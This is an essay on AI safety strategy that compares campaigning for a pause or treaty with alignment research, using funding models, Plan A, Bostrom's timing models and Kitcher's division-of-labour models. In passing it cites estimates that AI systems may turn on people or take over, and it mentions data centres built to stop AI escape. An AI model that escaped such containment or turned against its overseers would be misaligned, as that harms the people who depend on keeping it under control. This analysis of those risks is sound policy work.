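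PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI, told volunteers in a 2026 training that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work. One critic called such lukewarm support a terrible mistake, arguing that people will need alignment research if no treaty arrives. A volunteer who had attended the training replied that he supported many kinds of alignment work, though he expected most of them to fail. This is a little evidence of the lack of enthusiasm for research that Ngo predicted, but nobody has shown that alignment has lost researchers or money because of it.

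Advocacy might backfire in other ways too. *We're Not Ready* warns that campaigning for a pause now could produce a partial one, in which some countries stop and others don't. Dickens thinks much past advocacy did backfire, because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be. He therefore wants advocates to stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. He concluded from his own research that peaceful protests increase public support, and he infers that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either. That inference seems reasonable for public opinion, but it doesn't address a partial pause, which could happen even if the public liked the campaign.

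### Shutdown or controlled slowdown

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how far to go. MIRI favours a global shutdown, in which nobody may develop more capable systems. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a controlled slowdown, in which development continues slowly and carefully and AI systems do much of the alignment research. Both approaches depend on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the two countries, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the Plan A team wants them to agree to a "verified slowdown".

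Raemon, in *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, doubts the common view that a shutdown is much less feasible than a controlled takeoff. Either plan requires governments to gather the most powerful chips in places where others can inspect them, which would be a huge political achievement. World leaders who had agreed to that would already be taking AI far more seriously than they do today, so other drastic measures would be easier too. A shutdown is also simpler, since "everyone stop" is easier to agree on than a rule that separates safe training runs from unsafe ones, and it gives companies fewer chances to sway the regulator in their favor. In a later exchange, a supporter of the shutdown described it as all of Plan A plus two or three more steps.

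A supporter of Plan A replied that a shutdown was probably a bit harder politically, but not obviously so, because people who dislike technology in general would prefer it to a plan that automates much of the economy. Neither side treated feasibility as the main disagreement. Plan A may not be very feasible either. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by letting Chinese companies catch up, and that Washington is likely to reject it for that reason.

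The dispute over feasibility might hardly matter to a small donor choosing today. Raemon expects campaigners to start with whatever cooperation they can get, and ways of monitoring chips would help with either plan.

How long an agreement would last matters more. A supporter of Plan A said his group had war-gamed several such agreements and they often broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the risk stayed the same every year, an agreement would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30.

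The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% assumes that people carry out the plan well. If half of such agreements failed within ten years, and failure left the chance at 20%, the overall chance would fall to about 58%. For a shutdown that failed at the same rate but needed 30 years to do as much good, it would be about 29%. This roughly explains why the author ranks a shutdown below Plan A.

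The calculation depends on treating an agreement that fails early as worthless. But 20 years of a planned 30-year shutdown might produce a lot of useful research. A failed agreement could also leave the world worse off, because a new race would start with far more chips. Under Plan A, countries would destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a betrayed country would have strong reasons not to. One reader asked why a shutdown couldn't include destroying many existing chips at the start, to slow any later race. The yearly risk of collapse could fall as inspections become routine, or rise as better software makes dangerous AI possible on hardware that is easier to hide.

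The two sides also seem to disagree widely about how much extra years would help alignment. One supporter of Plan A said that what matters is how alignment's chance of success rises with extra years, and that his group was trying to survey the people whose judgement it most respected. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but that a few years plausibly might be with huge numbers of trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. On that view, a shutdown that bans such systems gives up most of the benefit of waiting. Ngo was more doubtful. When someone asked him about a perfectly enforced ban on AI experiments while scholars worked out the theory, he compared it to asking medieval theologians to discover the laws of physics.

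Many supporters of a shutdown think that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. They therefore expect extra effort on a slowdown to add little to its chance of success, and think the years would be better spent on theory or on making people smart enough to solve the problem themselves. Even on an optimistic view, enhanced children would need decades to grow up, which makes that version of the plan especially vulnerable to the shutdown collapsing. Neither side has conclusive evidence, and the AI Futures Project itself says that a shutdown might be the better plan.

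The 95%, 50% and 20% estimates also suggest that technical experts who want to help with prevention could do so by working out how to run a slowdown well. If there were a 10% chance of a slowdown, and it would be crude by default, making sure it was well run would add 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a great future. To add as much, campaigners would have to raise the chance of a crude slowdown from 10% to 25%. These estimates are one person's guesses, but the technical work would be valuable even if the gap between a good and a bad slowdown were half as large, as Thiergart's argument about safety standards implies.

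### Does pessimism about policy fulfil itself?

Some campaigners think a halt is unlikely partly because many people who would welcome one keep saying it's unlikely. A PauseAI volunteer described meeting a former MIRI researcher who was very worried about AI but declined to sign a petition, saying a shutdown wasn't feasible. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, the director of PauseAI US accuses the effective altruism community of setting the terms of the debate so that the case for advocacy can never win.

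Donors' expectations about a campaign can, in principle, be self-fulfilling. Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of success with $20 million and a 20% chance with $500 million, and donors support only routes with at least a 10% chance. If they expect the campaign to stay small, they won't give and its chance will stay at 2%, but if they expect it to grow, they will give and its chance will rise to 20%. Donors can avoid this problem by looking at marginal effect. The extra $480 million buys 18 percentage points, or about 0.4 points per $10 million, which is far more than either hypothetical route in the report's first table. A small donor might still hesitate, because on an S-shaped curve the first few million could achieve very little unless others followed.

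But if governments would refuse a halt however much campaigners spent, the chance would be 2% at either level of funding, and the pessimists would be right. Asking pessimists what the chance would be if the campaign had plenty of money would show whether they mostly doubt that other donors will contribute (an answer of 20%) or doubt that governments would agree to a halt (an answer of 2%).

In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one critic objects that a pause of any meaningful length is "incredibly unlikely to occur". Yanni Kyriacos, replying to another of the critic's points, says that an argument against a pause as a policy isn't an argument against an organisation that campaigns for one, especially for funders who think on the margin. The same reasoning applies to the objection that a pause is unlikely. PauseAI could be a good use of money if it made some useful rule more likely,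 or made a pause even slightly more likely.

Signing the petition is easier to justify than donating, because it takes a few seconds and even a tiny effect could make it worthwhile. A policy's feasibility also depends partly on how many people say they want it. The volunteer who told the story asked people who would prefer a shutdown but don't expect one to say both things in public. Officials who hear only "proceed with caution" may conclude that nobody wants anything stronger. Another commenter, who works on alignment because he doubts a shutdown will happen, agreed and said he would keep saying clearly that the world should shut AI development down.

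Alignment research could suffer from the same problem. The commenter on MIRI's update who defended original research worried that widespread hopelessness would make people less likely to try. If the field's best-known pessimists tell a brilliant student that nobody can solve alignment, the student might well do something else, which would make the pessimists slightly more likely to be right.

But pessimism probably isn't the main reason more donors don't fund policy work. Even donors who think a halt is possible may hold back, because large foundations face legal and reputational limits on political giving, some donors fear that advocacy backfires, and Dickens notes that advocacy can carry less prestige than research.

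### If everyone agreed on the odds

Even if Dickens, MIRI and Ngo all accepted that alignment has a 10% chance of success and a treaty 5%, Dickens would still think policy needs money more, and Ngo could still reply that culture and talent matter more than money. Thiergart could still think MIRI's staff should do research, because the choice depends on what they are good at. Supporters of a shutdown and of a controlled slowdown would still disagree about whether to use AI systems to help with alignment during the extra years.

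People who agree on the odds could also disagree about timing. Dickens favours advocacy over policy research partly because he thinks that transformative AI has a 25–75% chance of arriving within five years and that most current safety work helps only if it takes much longer. Someone who expected it in 2050 might accept his odds for a treaty but spend the next decade working out what the treaty should say.

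People who agree on the odds of success can still disagree about slowing AI because they value different things. Dickens argues that a delay of a few decades does little harm compared with the risk of extinction, provided that future generations matter about as much as the present one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to object, because many of those people would die during a long delay without the medical advances that AI might bring. Some people also think a superintelligence under Chinese control would be much worse than one under a democracy, so they would refuse concessions that others would make.

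An alignment researcher can be quite wrong about the chance of a treaty without misjudging the value of alignment work by much. In the formula for a temporary halt, one more point in alignment's chance without a halt is worth 0.98 points if the chance of a halt is 2%, and 0.80 points if it is 20%. Errors about alignment's chance can matter more to a treaty campaigner, because the value of the campaign can change by a factor of two depending on whether that chance is 2% or 33% without a halt, even if everyone agrees on what a halt would achieve.

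## When the overall chance of success should decide

A small donor who is free to choose among strategies can rank them by how much a little extra effort would raise each one's chance of success. Someone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars, or who must pick one policy and give up the rest, has to compare the overall chance of a good outcome under each option.

### Large sums

A large gift moves a route along its curve, and the slope changes on the way. What matters is the difference in height between the two ends:

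gain from a sum S = P(x + S) − P(x)

If nobody has funded a route before, P(x) is close to zero, so the gain nearly equals the chance of success the route would have with the money. A funder that can build up a whole route from nothing should therefore care a lot about that chance, rather than the chance the route has today.

Suppose a foundation is considering two new projects, a publicity campaign for a treaty and a long programme of alignment research. With S in millions of dollars, they would raise the chance of a good outcome by

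campaign: 3 × (1 − e^(−S/50)) points

research: 30 × (1 − e^(−S/1,000)) points

The campaign gets results quickly but can never add more than 3 points. The research is slow but could eventually add 30.

| Size of gift | Gain from the campaign | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06 points | 0.03 points |
| $50 million | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| $100 million | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |
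| $500 million | 3.0 points | 11.8 points |

The first million does twice as much good in the campaign as in research, but $500 million does almost four times as much good in research. If the whole gift has to go to one project, research becomes the better choice once the gift exceeds about $86 million.

If the gains simply add up, the foundation would do better still by giving about $57 million to the campaign and $443 million to research, for a gain of 12.8 points. It could find that split by marginal reasoning, giving each additional million to whichever option would gain more from it, because the returns to both diminish throughout. But if the research achieved nothing until it had received $200 million, the foundation would follow the same procedure and put all $500 million into the campaign, gaining 3 points, when putting it all into research would gain 7.8.

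In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan make a similar distinction between adding a little to what others spend and deciding where most of the total goes. They think governments are usually in the second position. In their view, success against Covid took many policies, all carried out well, and no single policy was ten times as good as the next. A government that looked only for the best use of one more dollar could easily have missed the combination it needed.

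### Policies that exclude each other

A government can pay for alignment research and treaty inspectors at the same time, but it can't both race to superintelligence and halt. In the earlier formula for a temporary halt, h was the chance that governments agree to one, s the chance of a good outcome with a halt, and u the chance without one. A campaigner estimates the value of a campaign by multiplying s − u by the small change in h it can bring about. A government that controls the decision sets h to 0 or 1, so it only has to compare s with u. If its advisers oppose a halt because governments have only a 10% chance of agreeing to one, they are treating the government's own decision as something it can't control.

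No government controls the decision alone. In the earlier example, s was 60% and u was 33%. Suppose the United States offers China a halt, and a refusal would damage relations and lower the chance of a good outcome to 30%. The offer is then worth making if China has more than about an 11% chance of accepting, or any chance at all if a refusal would do no harm.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still favour it because they think a race would be more dangerous.

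### Plan A as advice to governments

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is the fullest recent comparison of this kind. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that its four principles are to buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread the technology widely, and keep progress reversible in case the deal breaks down.

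Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. Development would continue under a ceiling that both countries raise together, and stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems would work on alignment inside data centres built to prevent their escape. Superintelligence would follow only when people trust the results.

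The plan also includes an argument against going too slowly. Arms control between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Chips hidden from inspectors could eventually support a secret project. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that such a project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%.

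According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid a catastrophe is therefore only about 4–17%. A government choosing a policy would instead use the roughly 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe once the plan is in place. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare, but that estimate doesn't affect whether they should adopt it.

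None of this helps a donor decide where to send $10,000. It doesn't fully settle what a government should do either, because the American government in the story makes only good decisions. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the plan before publication, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. A real government should use an estimate of risk that includes its own likely mistakes. If it had an even chance of bungling the plan, and bungling raised the risk of catastrophe from Kokotajlo's 15% to 45%, its overall risk would be 30%. That is still well below his estimate for the current course.

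### Bostrom's timing models

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also compares whole policies, but he counts only the interests of people now alive. His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, if all goes well, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

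(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out waiting. In the second model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes at about 2.5% a year. It pays to wait as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than it costs in deaths before it. Bostrom's formula gives these results for an initial risk of 50%:

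| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest waits are in between.

Bostrom then finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, while expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. The most important complication he adds is to split the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to reach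 that point. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance.

This is closer to Plan A than it looks, because under both, much of the waiting happens once very capable systems are available to study. They differ mainly in how long the wait lasts and how fast AI development proceeds before it.

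The results depend heavily on whose interests count. In the row with a 10% yearly cut, the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 38 for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives and thinks other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, and he doesn't treat his models as policy advice, because nobody can simply choose the date. Attempts to change it can also cause harm themselves.

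### Counting the damage to other routes

Campaigning for a halt can change more than the chance of getting one. For small changes, the full effect on the chance of a good outcome is

(s − u) × change in h + (1 − h) × change in u + h × change in s

With the earlier figures (h = 10%, s = 60%, u = 33%), raising the chance of a halt by one point raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.27 points. The campaign cancels that gain if it also lowers the chance of a good outcome if there is no halt by 0.3 points. If the chance of a halt were 50%, that reduction would have to be about 0.53 points to cancel the same gain. An unlikely policy deserves more caution about side effects because people will probably face them without getting the policy.

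Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a push for one, could go wrong. Some would lower u. AI companies might unite and cut safety researchers off from money and influence. If people ignore a warning and no disaster follows, they may trust the next warning less. Talk of how powerful AI will be could also make governments race harder. Others would lower s. For example, an exemption for national security might push the work into military projects. Even a failed campaign might help, by bringing more money for safety research as a milder alternative. Bostrom calls the dangers "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. The list is therefore a reason to check a campaign's tactics, but it doesn't settle whether campaigning is worthwhile.

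Alignment research can also do harm if companies use its results to justify going faster. In the earlier example, alignment's chance of success was 33% with five years to go and research at today's pace. Making research 10% faster raises it to 35.5%. But if the results also bring superintelligence forward by five and a half months, the gain disappears. If they make governments less interested in a halt as well, the overall effect is negative.

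Some acceleration of this kind is harmless. In Bostrom's table, raising the yearly cut in risk from 10% to 50% moves the best launch date more than five years earlier because the system becomes safer sooner, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 3.4%. The danger is that companies will speed up by more than the research warrants, which seems a real possibility when they are competing.

Drastic tactics raise a further problem when many people can act alone. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* illustrates this "unilateralist's curse" with scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Suppose ten campaigners consider a stunt that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If anyone can go ahead alone, there is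 a 65% chance that somebody does. If a majority must agree, the chance is well below 1%. 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view on risky actions, which seems sensible for AI campaigners who share a reputation.

### When everyone follows the same advice

If one more person would achieve more in prevention than in alignment, moving someone from alignment to prevention raises the chance of a good outcome. With diminishing returns, these gains end once an additional person would achieve the same on every route that has people working on it, as in Koopman's search model. 80,000 Hours similarly advises communities to add people to the best area until its returns fall to those of the next best, then add people to both.

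People who choose separately can overshoot or undershoot this point. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) tells of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so every chemist uses X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

In one of Kitcher's models, a method that n people work on succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k is how quickly its chance approaches p as more people join. Suppose p is 60% for X-rays and 20% for toy models, k is 0.05 for both, and only one method can work. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, they have a 59.6% chance of finding the structure. If 61 use X-rays and 39 build models, the chance is 74.3%, and one more chemist would raise it by about the same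 amount by joining either group.

In Kitcher's other model, each method needs a critical mass of people. The group should pursue both methods if fully staffing one takes less than half the workforce, but put everyone on the method more likely to succeed if full staffing takes the whole workforce. A very small field whose methods all need large teams should therefore choose by the chance of success with full staffing.

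Advice based on the value of one more person can itself cause crowding. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on prevention, and doubling either group would raise the chance of success by the same amount. One more person is then worth ten times as much in prevention, but only 450 people should move, which would leave 550 in each group. If all 1,000 alignment researchers read the same article and switch, nobody is left on alignment. They could avoid this without talking to each other if each switched with a 45% probability, but few people would choose a career at random. Retraining takes years, so too many could switch before anyone noticed that the gap had closed.

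Gavin and Jan call putting everything into the top option "argmax", after the mathematical function that picks out the highest value. They complain that it leaves nothing for exploring unfamiliar options, and that small changes in the rankings make people jump between causes, which in some cases they have seen has wasted years. They propose "softmax" instead, which gives each option a share that rises exponentially with its estimated value, at a rate set by a parameter called temperature. With three options worth 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 87%, 12% and 2%. The community would start at a high temperature and lower it as people learn more.

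This is a reasonable remedy for overconfidence, but it doesn't solve the allocation problem. The shares depend on a temperature that somebody has to choose, and they don't reflect how quickly returns diminish, so they would equalise marginal effects only by luck. Gavin and Jan accept that an "enlightened" argmax, which allowed for crowding, personal strengths and the value of information, could do everything they want. They object that hardly anyone can calculate it, so people copy the rankings of a few organisations.

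An AI safety researcher replied that readers might take the post as a reason to avoid alignment, when too few people were going into it. Another commenter thought that other important fields were progressing slowly because their best people kept leaving for alignment. Both agree that not everyone should go into one field, but they disagree about whether too many people have already gone into alignment, which a formula can't settle.

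*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* advises individuals to do roughly what Gavin and Jan warn communities against. A newcomer assigns chances to human-level AI arriving in 2027, 2032 or 2042, makes the best plan for each date, and estimates how much each plan would reduce the risk if its date proved right. The newcomer then multiplies each plan's risk reduction by the chance of its date and follows the plan with the highest product. If the chances are 40%, 35% and 25%, and the plans would reduce the risk by 1, 3 and 8 units, the products are 0.4, 1.05 and 2. The newcomer should therefore plan for 2042, the least likely date, perhaps by starting a doctorate.

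The post asks what would happen if everyone did this. One commenter answered that a whole community of doctoral students would produce less research now. Another thought people overestimate how long they need to train, and said that being one of 300 researchers seems more useful than being one of 1,500. If enough people plan for 2042, the 8 units will shrink, and someone who can help in 2027 will become more valuable.

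Individuals can therefore keep picking the single best plan, as long as they judge it by how many others will be working on it when they arrive. This fits the philosopher Greaves's view in *Doing good together* that people need to coordinate, but that reasoning about individual choices isn't fundamentally missing anything. 80,000 Hours goes further and suggests that a community in complete agreement about priorities should put about 40% of its people in the best area and spread the rest over several others, with about 10% going to areas with a high probability of success. This is probably partly because visible successes make outsiders take a community more seriously.

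### Abandoning a route

Overall chances also help people decide when to give up. In Kitcher's first model, the less likely method deserves workers only if

p₂ > p₁ × e^(−kN)

where N is the size of the field. With 100 chemists and a 60% chance for the better method, the other is worth pursuing until its chance falls below 0.4%. With only 20 chemists, they should drop it at 22%. A large field can afford long shots that a small one can't, because the extra people would add so little to the favourite.

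These are chances with unlimited effort, so a low chance on the present budget isn't enough reason to leave. Even below the cut-off, a few people might stay. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists went on developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks it was good that they did, and he says the same of the last chemists who defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, although those chemists turned out to be wrong. His argument is about keeping a small minority on an unlikely idea, so if hundreds of people are working on a failing line of research, it doesn't justify keeping them all there.

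### Preparing for the likeliest future

The likeliest future can be very different from the one with the best policy, and people have to prepare for it too. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five levels of political will. His Plan A resembles the one above, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to reduce the risk. In Plan D, only a small team inside the company works on this, with little computing power, and in Plan E there is almost no effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, yet he concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D.

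As with Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, work is more valuable when the future it would help in is more likely. If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening and Plan D has a 45% chance, cutting the takeover risk within Plan D by one percentage point lowers the total risk nine times as much as the same cut within Plan A. But people can also change which future happens. By Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.68 points, compared with 0.45 for the one-point cut within Plan D. His advice therefore depends on both how hard it is to change political will and which plan is most likely.

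The AI Futures Project also prepares for less welcome futures. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a guide, published with the project's recommended plan, to what a responsible company should do in a Plan C world. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo also suggests smaller measures governments could take before any deal with China, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and making companies use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for research.
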